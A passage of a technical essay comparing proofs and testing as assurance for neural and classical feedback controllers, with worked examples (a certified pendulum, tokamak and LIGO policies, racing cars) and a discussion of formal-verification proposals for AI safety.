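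Finding P and the λᵢ is a convex problem when the weights are fixed, but not when the weights must be chosen too. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train first, then test the inequality and retrain if it fails. The 2024 method of Junnarkar and colleagues instead includes a step that projects the controller onto a set for which they can certify a chosen disk margin.

Quadratic constraints can also handle delays, but the matrices become large. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, avoid this by bounding the network as a whole. They trained a network to imitate a PID controller and proved that, for measurements y between 0 and 4.5, its output lies between −3y and −2.44y. Their plant has three states, uncertain coefficients and an unknown delay. For plants whose states never become negative, two checks on the matrices at the extremes of these ranges prove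 stability for a delay of any length. The checks took about 50 microseconds, while the quadratic-constraint method took 2.2 seconds on one version of the problem and could not certify the other.

The conditions imply that the undelayed part of the plant is stable by itself, so they exclude an aircraft such as the X-29, as Matsutani and colleagues' theorem also does. In Montazeri and Siami's example, all the growth comes from a term with the same delay as the control.

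### Training a storage function and checking it by branch and bound

A quadratic constraint replaces a known function, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation of motion, with a range of possible functions. The 2026 method of Junnarkar and colleagues keeps the known function and uses quadratic constraints only for what is unknown about the plant.

Training produces a controller together with a *storage function* V, a generalization of a Lyapunov function. V may rise when disturbances act on the plant, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance and the resulting error. For stability alone, V must never rise. Junnarkar and colleagues build V by multiplying a quadratic xᵀPx by a factor that a second small network adjusts.

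The region to certify is the set of states where the Lyapunov function V is at most some level c. From every state in the region, and for every allowed model error, V must not rise at the next step, so the system cannot leave the region. During training, the algorithm tests this condition at random states, then follows gradients to look for the worst failures. It adjusts the controller and V to remove them, and when it finds no more, it tries a larger region. This search can still miss a small set of failing states between the ones it tests.

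*Branch and bound* can rule that out. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. A crude lower bound takes the smallest x² and the largest x separately and gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove the claim. Cutting the interval in half raises the bounds to −0.2 and −0.45. Once every piece is narrower than 0.05, all the bounds are positive, so a finite number of checks proves the claim for every x in the interval. Junnarkar and colleagues use the program α,β-CROWN, which finds tighter bounds and works on many pieces at once. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

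### A certified pendulum

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated half-metre pendulum that a motor balances upright. The controller is a recurrent network with 8 ReLU nodes and 2 internal states, which give it memory. The model error is an extra torque w, and at every instant |w| is at most 25 per cent of the torque the controller commands. This bound covers every motor whose gain stays between 0.75 and 1.25 times the modelled value, even if the gain varies over time.

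The certificate guarantees that for every error in this set and every starting state in the region, the state stays in the region and V never rises. A disk margin likewise holds for every error in its set, and the proof applies to a real pendulum under the same assumption, that the set contains the real model error. The table gives the size of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

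| Method | Certified area, rad·rad/s | Time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, same controller and V | 6.0 | 21 |
| Branch and bound, V trained | 7.1 | 106 |
| Branch and bound, controller and V trained | 8.1 | 115 |

For scale, an ellipse with an area of 8.1 could reach 46° from upright and 3.2 radians per second. One with an area of 0.80 could reach 14° and 1 radian per second.

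Most of the improvement came from the checking method rather than the training. With the same controller and the same V, branch and bound certified 7.6 times the area because it used the real sine and torque limit. Training both the controller and V added another 35 per cent.

Another experiment had no model error but allowed an outside disturbance of up to 10 per cent of the motor's maximum torque. The certified area grew from 0.16 to 12.5. The gradient search found no failures up to an area of 13.1, so the verifier underestimated the area by at most about 5 per cent. The performance guarantee is weak, however, because it limits the overall size of the state only to 100 times that of the disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state. It would therefore allow a steady disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton-metres to produce an average state of 7.5, in mixed units of radians and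 radians per second. The more useful result is that the pendulum stays in the certified region.

### What the pendulum certificate leaves out

The certificate is local partly because the motor's torque is limited. If the gain is only 0.75, the motor's greatest torque just balances gravity at 50° from upright. No controller could recover the pendulum from rest beyond that angle, so a linear controller would have a local certificate too. The reported area includes an angle and velocity if some setting of the network's memory puts the whole loop inside the region, so the certified area may be smaller for a controller that always starts with its memory at zero.

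The proof concerns a discretized model that advances in 0.01-second steps and holds the rate of change constant during each step. Near the upright position, an uncontrolled fall grows by 3.35 per cent per step in the original equation and by 3.29 per cent in the discretized one. The uncertainty set does not formally include this tiny discrepancy. The verifier also handles only strict inequalities, but both sides of the condition are zero at the target state. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore exclude a ball of radius about 0.03 around that state, so a complete proof would need a separate argument there.

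The assumed error is modest by classical standards. The gain ranges from 0.75 to 1.25, or −2.5 to +1.9 dB, compared with the customary margin of 6 dB. The error bound also excludes any lag in the motor, because a lagging motor still delivers some torque when the commanded torque passes through zero, and the error is then more than 25 per cent of the command. The controller measures the angle and velocity exactly, whereas Doyle's example became fragile when the controller had to estimate part of the state.

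Size is the hardest restriction to remove. The pendulum and the network each have two states, and the model error adds one more variable, so the verifier searched five dimensions. This search took 96 of the 115 minutes on a computer with a fast graphics processor. By comparison, the full model of the EXL-50U tokamak has 386 states.

### A neural law that outperforms every linear controller

Someone might ask why anyone would certify a network when a linear controller is so much easier to analyse. Calafiore and El Ghaoui give one answer for the unstable plant

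x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with |u| ≤ 1,

which starts at a random x₀ between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of x² over all time, with or without discounting.

The first command of a linear controller with any finite amount of memory has the form d + κx₀. It stays within the limit for every x₀ only if |d| + |κ| ≤ 1. The next state is (1.5 + κ)x₀ + d, and under this constraint its mean square is smallest when κ = −1 and d = 0, where it equals 1/12. Later steps cannot offset this cost because no term of the cost is negative.

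A network with two ReLU nodes can compute u = −1.5x and clip the result to between −1 and 1. If |x₀| is at most 2/3, the state reaches zero in one step. Otherwise its magnitude shrinks to at most 0.5, and it reaches zero at the next step. The mean square of the state is 1/36 after one step, a third of the best linear value, and zero after that. The network therefore outperforms every finite-order linear controller that keeps u within the same limits.

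The theorem is weaker evidence for neural networks than it may seem, because the winning law is a linear gain with a clipped output, which engineers have used for as long as actuators have had limits. This law falls outside the theorem's linear class because controllers in that class may never command more than the actuator can deliver. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also point out that no such result can hold against arbitrary nonlinear feedback, since their network is an example of it.

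They leave robustness margins as an open problem, but this plant's tolerance to a constant gain error is easy to calculate. Suppose the real input gain is g instead of 1. The linear law u = −x gives x⁺ = (1.5 − g)x, which is stable for g between 0.5 and 2.5. Near zero, the clipped law gives x⁺ = 1.5(1 − g)x, which is stable only if g is below 1.67. For larger states, the clipping sets the lower limit, which is again 0.5 if the plant starts between −1 and 1. The network performs better on the nominal plant than the linear law but tolerates a smaller increase in gain.

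### Copying a controller that already has a proof

*Model predictive control* solves an optimization problem at every step to plan the next few commands, then applies the first one. It can come with proofs of stability, but the optimization may be too slow for a small computer. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) design a controller that tolerates any input error up to ε, then train a network to copy its commands. They treat the network's copying error as one more disturbance, so the controller's stability proof also applies to the network if that error never exceeds ε.

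To limit the error between training points, they use bounds on how fast each control law can change. If the network is accurate to within e at the training points, and the two laws change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then every state needs a training point within

(ε − e)/(L₁ + L₂).

For a simulated chemical reactor with four states, this distance was 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million training points. The network ran about 35 times faster than the original controller. In 16,000 test evaluations its largest error was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05.

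A weakness of the certificate is that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L₁, the bound for the original controller, from finite differences at 10,000 states. The true maximum could be higher at a state they did not sample. The original control law can also change abruptly between regions, so the theorem requires a suitable training point in the same region as each state, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 rather than in every case. The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The reactor needed about 50 points along each state variable, so the same spacing with six state variables would take roughly 16 billion.

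### Policies on real machines

The certified networks described so far have controlled only simulated plants. For policies that have run on large physical machines, the evidence is instead mainly simulations under varied conditions and recorded results from the hardware.

In 2022 Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind published a policy for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne that turned raw magnetic measurements directly into coil commands. The main evidence for its robustness was that it was trained in a simulator and then worked on the real plasma. DeepMind's follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), acknowledged that reinforcement learning had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control. It reported up to 65 per cent better shape accuracy in simulation, and new experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. *High-Fidelity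 Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a policy that controlled the plasma's shape on China's HL-3 for 400 milliseconds of a discharge, with the usual PID controller in charge before and after. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) covers planned shutdowns instead of feedback control, but it tests robustness more directly. Its training varied the plasma's initial conditions and dynamics. After a few trial shots, five high-performance shots in a row ended safely, and two further attempts succeeded at a plasma current about 20 per cent higher, where TCV had no shutdown data for that type of plasma. The paper urges caution because the numbers are so small.

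LIGO detects gravitational waves with lasers and suspended mirrors, and the pressure of the laser light makes one of the mirrors' tilting motions unstable. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a policy to control this motion on a linear model that they had identified from measurements. They randomized the frequency of the instability and the strength of the seismic noise during training, then tested the finished policy in simulation on plants that differed from the nominal one. It ran on the Livingston observatory for more than 10 minutes in December 2024 and cut the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30. An earlier version ran in April and August, and the total time on the instrument was well over an hour. The model matched the real plant well above 0.1 Hz. But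 the instability depends on the mirrors' curvature, which drifts for a few hours until the mirrors reach thermal equilibrium, so a 10-minute run covers little of that drift. Even after more than a decade of improvements, the classical controller that the policy replaced had a gain margin of 6 dB but a phase margin of only 15 to 20°, less than half the customary 45°.

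## Whether the gap in assurance is one of kind or of degree

Neural policies like LIGO's are backed by simulations and operating time, but not by a proof. Anyone who holds that classical and neural controllers differ in kind (premise 4 of the argument set out at the start) must believe that a proof gives a kind of assurance that no amount of testing could match. On the opposing view, proofs and tests both reduce the probability that the hardware fails, and differ only in how much they reduce it.

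### Infinitely many plants and the smallest dangerous error

One argument for a difference in kind is that a disk margin guarantees stability for every complex factor in a region, and no number of trials could check them all. Defenders of testing can answer that random trials also support a conclusion about infinitely many plants. If 3,000 randomly chosen plants all work, probably no more than about 0.1 per cent of the whole set would fail.

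That conclusion allows exceptions, which matter more for a single machine than for a factory. The random draw of a rocket's dynamics happens once, when somebody builds it. If the rocket is among the 0.1 per cent, the controller fails on every flight, rather than on one in a thousand, until someone changes the rocket or the controller.

A margin calculation also identifies the smallest error that would destabilize the loop, such as 23 per cent more gain with 23° more lag in the third-order example. Engineers can then ask whether the hardware might behave like that. Three thousand successful trials don't identify such an error. A computer search may find a dangerous error for a neural policy, but it can't alone prove that no smaller one exists.

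This advantage holds for a single linear loop, where the calculation is easy, but it shrinks for complicated loops, including classical ones. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) points out that many exact worst-case problems in robust control are NP-hard, and that the usual approximations can be very conservative. It credits two groups, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and Khargonekar and Tikku, with working out how many random samples are needed to replace the exact answer. The software in *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) offers both random sampling and worst-case analysis for a classical problem, the control of the DEMETER satellite. Control engineers therefore already accept tests where proofs would take too much computation.

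### Behaviour outside the set

The third argument for a difference in kind concerns plants that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers can predict how a linear loop deteriorates on such plants. If the real gain of the third-order loop is 10 per cent above its limit of 3.6, the closed-loop poles give an oscillation whose amplitude doubles about every 17 seconds, which may leave time to react. By contrast, a network trained on one range of inputs may respond quite differently to inputs just outside it.

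*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2019) tests this directly. A network steered a small car along a hallway and round a corner, using distances read from a laser scanner. A verification program tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. It succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 laser rays.

Each network then drove the real car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. The verified model did not account for the fact that the scanner may register no wall where a ray hits a reflective surface. Adding up the published results gives the following numbers of runs in which the car hit no wall.

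| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two verified networks failed abruptly outside the set, as the argument predicts. One fell from nine safe runs in ten to none, and the other from nine to two. But the other five verified networks, trained with a different algorithm, fell only from 46 safe runs in 50 to 45. Simulation could also reproduce this difference once someone knew about the reflections. With five rays missing near the corner, the network that had no safe runs on the exposed course was safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs, while two of the steady networks were safe in 75 and 83 per cent.

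The paper concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe performance when the surfaces are covered, but the left-hand column shows that verified networks were safe in 91 per cent of those runs and unverified ones in 90 per cent. The scanner still produced faults in the covered hallway, and at least one caused a crash. Proving that the car would never touch a wall made little visible difference, because the real scanner sometimes behaved in ways the model did not include.

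Linear loops can also deteriorate in ways that their margins don't reveal, because a margin gives the size of error at which instability begins but not how fast the share of unstable plants grows beyond it. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, compare two linear controllers for the plant q/(s − p), with nominal values q = 50 and p = −10. Controller A is 4000/(s + 40), and controller B is a constant gain of 10. A is stable for every plant whose parameters are both within 49.6 of nominal, while B's limit is 46.4, so A has the larger margin. But if the parameters can be off by as much as 60 and every plant in that range counts equally, A is unstable for 16 per cent of the plants and B for 7.5 per cent.

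Engineers can compute such proportions for any controller they can simulate, including a network. For a linear controller, they can often do it more conveniently with a formula. Either way, they have to know how the plant might differ from the model. The prediction for a linear loop also stops applying once an actuator reaches its limit, as the X-43A booster's rudder actuator did.

### What both types of controller depend on

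The case for a difference of degree starts from the coverage assumption. Every linear controller depends on it, according to Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*. They prove that if a controller stabilizes a single-loop plant over some finite range of its uncertain coefficients, some value outside that range makes the loop unstable.

Their example of a range that is hard to choose is a draining water tank. In a linear model of the tank, one coefficient is proportional to 1/√H, where H is the water level. The coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so any finite range leaves out some water levels. Neural controllers face the same problem. In *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024), a mismatch between model and hardware degraded both the neural controllers and the predictive controller they learned to imitate.

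Measurements can refute a certificate's stated assumptions. This is an advantage over careless testing, where a team reports only that a controller worked in simulation. But a team that trains a policy on randomly varied plants can publish the range of variation, and data can then show that the real plant lies outside it. The team still has no proof that the policy works for every plant within that range.

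Some neural controllers do have such a proof, which is another reason to reject a difference in kind. The theorem behind Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum certificate places no condition on the type of controller, and they note that their method also works for linear ones. The pendulum is a very small system, and nobody has a comparable certificate for a policy that runs a tokamak. That is a strong reason not to treat the tokamak policy as certified, but one certified network is enough to refute the general claim that neural controllers lack such a proof. The relevant comparison is between controllers with a proof and controllers without one, and each group includes both neural and linear controllers.

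### Adding up the risks

The two positions are easier to compare with numbers. Call the chance that the real plant lies outside the uncertainty set the *coverage risk*, and the chance that the controller fails on a plant inside the set the *inside risk*. Every failure happens either outside the set or inside it, so

P(failure) ≤ P(plant outside set) + P(failure given plant inside set).

The sum is an upper limit because it counts every plant outside the set as a failure.

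A certificate makes the inside risk zero for whatever kind of failure it rules out. Tests can only bound it. If the controller fails on a fraction p of the plants in the set, the chance that N independent random trials all succeed is (1 − p)^N. For confidence c, this gives the number of trials needed as

N = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p).

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to decide how many under-age faces an age-estimation program should classify without a mistake. With c = 0.95 and p = 0.001, N is 2,995, so 3,000 trials without a failure bound the inside risk at about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

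The totals below are illustrative and don't describe any real machine.

| Coverage risk | Total with a certificate | Total with 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.11 per cent |

A certificate is most useful to engineers who already understand their plant very well. If the coverage risk is 0.01 per cent, the certificate lowers the total risk by a factor of 11. If the coverage risk is 5 per cent, it removes only about a fiftieth of the total, and the engineers would do better to improve the plant model.

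The advantage in the second row also depends on how many trials engineers can run. About 30,000 clean trials would cut the inside risk to 0.01 per cent and the total to 0.02 per cent. Engineers can easily run that many trials in simulation, but not with real rocket launches. However, simulated trials can reduce only the inside risk, because the simulator draws its plants from the set that the engineers wrote down.

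Reducing the coverage risk requires measuring more hardware. By the counting rule for disk drives, if a set just covers 19 measured drives, the next drive has up to a 5 per cent chance of falling outside it. Reducing that limit to 0.01 per cent takes 9,999 drives. A team with one rocket can't estimate its coverage risk by counting and has to rely on judgement.

Disk drives also show how similar the assurance from a certificate and from testing can be. Suppose a factory measures N drives, scales its uncertainty set until it just covers them all, and proves that a controller is stable for the whole set. With 95 per cent confidence, at most a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/N) of later drives fall outside the set. If the factory instead runs an uncertified neural controller on the same N drives and sees no failure, the same bound applies, with the same confidence, to the fraction of later drives on which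 that controller fails. For 9,999 drives, the bound is 0.03 per cent.

The proof doesn't improve the statistics here, but it has other benefits. If engineers redesign the controller, they can check the new one against the same set without testing another drive, whereas they would have to test a redesigned neural controller from scratch. The certificate also covers every disturbance and starting state the theorem allows, while the tests cover only those that occurred on the bench.

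### What random trials miss

As with the X-43A's Monte Carlo runs, random trials can easily miss a small failure region. If one plant in 10,000 makes the controller fail, 3,000 trials will miss all such plants 74 per cent of the time. The bound of 0.1 per cent would still be correct, but a manufacturer that shipped a million units could expect about 100 to fail. An attempted proof over the same set would have exposed the problem, because it couldn't have succeeded.

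Sampling from the wrong distribution is a more serious problem, because it can make the bound itself wrong. Suppose the trials treat all plants in the set as equally likely, but real plants fall in the failure region ten times as often. The bound should then be 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. A certificate doesn't depend on a distribution within the set, so it can't be wrong in this way. This is probably the best reason to prefer a proof to a large number of simulations.

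The formula also assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 runs on each of 100 plants, they count as only 100 trials of how plants vary, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. How much such dependence matters depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who doubts independence can often end up almost as confident as one who doesn't. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a cautious assessor for whom a long enough run of successes eventually lowers confidence, because the successes may reflect dependence between the tests rather than a reliable program.

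Assurance is easy to overstate even in simple cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The formula gives only 63 per cent confidence in that claim, and at 95 per cent confidence the upper limit is three failures per million miles. The paper adds that the estimate may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars, which is another case of a wrong sampling distribution.

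### A certified controller that fails more often

A smaller upper limit on the risk doesn't guarantee a smaller risk, as Chen and colleagues show with the same plant, q/(s − p). This time the true parameters follow bell curves across plants. q averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and p averages −10 with a standard deviation of 10. The engineers assume that both parameters lie within 17 of their averages, which is true of 91 per cent of plants.

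Controller A, 30/(s + 10), stabilises every plant in that set. Controller B, a constant gain of 2, fails to stabilise the plants in one corner of the set, about 0.02 per cent of its area. The usual standard therefore certifies only A.

But A becomes unstable whenever p exceeds 10, however strongly the plant responds, because A's lag makes it too slow. This happens for 2.3 per cent of plants, all outside the set. B is unstable only if p exceeds 2q, which happens for 0.02 per cent of plants. A, the certified controller, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B. In another of their examples, the ratio is about 22,000.

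The example shows that the size of a certified set is a poor guide to the failure rate when plants often fall outside it. Chen and colleagues go further and take it as an argument for designs that accept a small risk inside the set. But the example is not evidence that uncertified controllers are generally safer, because A and B are both simple linear controllers and both have certificates. A's covers errors up to 17.5 and B's covers errors up to 16.7, so A counts as certified and B does not because the engineers chose 17 as the assumed limit.

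### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the late 1980s. C. A. R. Hoare had written that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of running it. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed in *Program verification: the very idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical, causal system. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of its performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

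*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten computer scientists, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". It accused him of attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field did not claim an absolute guarantee about hardware. In a reply printed with the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He denied thinking program proofs useless, and said only that nobody should pursue them in the false belief that they guarantee performance.

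Other critics argued instead that the gap between logic and hardware is too small to matter. Barwise attributes this view to Bevier, Smith and Young in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians. Their reason was that a physical logic gate nearly always behaves like its mathematical counterpart. Ladkin objects in *Fetzer*, a 2019 mailing-list post, that verification can't be impossible, because it takes one line to prove that a program meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but every program meets such a specification, so the proof gives no assurance about the machine.

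Barwise's own view fits control engineering best. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about the model corresponds to a fact about the world if the model fits well enough, and usually nobody can prove that it does. But people can have good evidence that it fits, and he thought models of computers were better than most.

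Every robustness certificate is a relative verification in Fetzer's sense, whether the controller is a linear law or a network, so his argument doesn't support a difference in kind between the two. It also doesn't show how much assurance a certificate gives, which depends on the size of the coverage risk. Digital circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1, so a model of a processor can be right almost all the time, and a proof then removes most of the remaining risk. Air flowing over a fin near Mach 1 has no such correction. The X-43A's 8 dB margin and the stability theorems that Rohrs and colleagues tested were both relative verifications whose models didn't fit the plant.

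### Safety relative to a world model

The dispute has come up again in proposals to prove that AI systems are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model. A robustness certificate has the same structure. The uncertainty set is the world model, stability is the specification, and the margin calculation is the verifier.

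They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, and they answer mainly that this objection applies to every approach to safety. Any method depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also say the model should include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

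For a controller that acts 100 times a second, with ε equal to one in a million, the guarantee falls to 70 per cent after an hour. The formula also suits errors that might arise at any moment better than errors present from the start. The X-43A's model was wrong before take-off, and a single coverage risk is a more natural description of that kind of error.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They put hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, in the top two levels, which they reserve for verified abstractions of physical law and for specifications that hold in all possible worlds. This is generous to control engineering, because much of an aircraft model comes from wind-tunnel data, and Chen and colleagues' theorem means that no linear controller can be stable in all possible worlds.

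Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes Fetzer's point with a newer example. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent. One commenter objected that the essay criticizes the most ambitious proposals and neglects narrower ones, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, and the narrower proposals are more like control certificates.

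In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. The X-43A case partly supports him, since investigating the fin actuators would have helped more than another proof. But engineers can do both, using a margin calculation to identify which errors are dangerous and so where to investigate.

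Safeguarded AI, the largest programme built on these ideas, has since moved towards systems with better models. The British research agency ARIA funds the programme, which began with a focus on controlling physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a broader set of mathematical tools, with verified network security as a likely first demonstration. The stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback in information technology, not the difficulty of modelling physics. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus and keeps physical control as a later aim. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. In the two-part sum, easier proofs remove the inside risk but leave the coverage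 risk unchanged.

### A gap in evidence and practice

A third position is that the gap is real but has little to do with the type of controller. Over decades, engineers working on classical control have made it standard practice to require a margin, measure it on the running machine, extend the range of operating conditions step by step and record what went wrong. Most neural policies are too new to have been through this process, but nothing prevents engineers from applying all of these practices to them.

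Several cases fit this view. The PID law on the EXL-50U tokamak is classical but has no certificate, so theorems about other classical controllers give it no assurance. The X-43A team used classical methods throughout, yet its thoroughly tested separation system worked and its lightly tested booster failed. In the racing-car experiment, the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than whether a network had passed verification.

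Bridges are a possible counterexample, because theory seems to have mattered most there. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But materials and inspection also improved over that period, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to theory.

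A more serious objection is that the type of controller affects how hard evidence is to gather and how long it stays valid. The racing-car researchers trained three larger networks with the same algorithm and settings, and on the exposed course the networks completed eight, four and no safe runs out of ten. A good record for one network was thus little evidence about the next, and testing might have to start over after every retraining. A linear law with a few gains is easier to inspect, and engineers can calculate the effect of a small change. This protection is considerable but incomplete, since new gains on the X-29 unexpectedly reduced its phase margin. Anyone who holds the third position has to accept that neural controllers will need more testing for the same confidence.

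*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) examines cases where the best controller in simulation is not the best on a real car. It recommends that researchers publish their hardware specifications, loop rates and full delay distributions so that others can make fair comparisons. An engineer would want the same information to check a phase margin.

Engineers can also check the coverage assumption while the machine runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the model, and a trusted backup controller that takes over if they don't, as does Ammann. The main controller can then be a network without a proof. The monitor has to be fast, because on the X-43A it would have had about a second and a half. The backup also needs a larger uncertainty set than the one the monitor has found to be wrong, or its own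 proof will no longer apply. A larger set usually means a slower controller, as with the flexible beam, which would be acceptable for bringing a machine safely to rest but not for steering a rocket.
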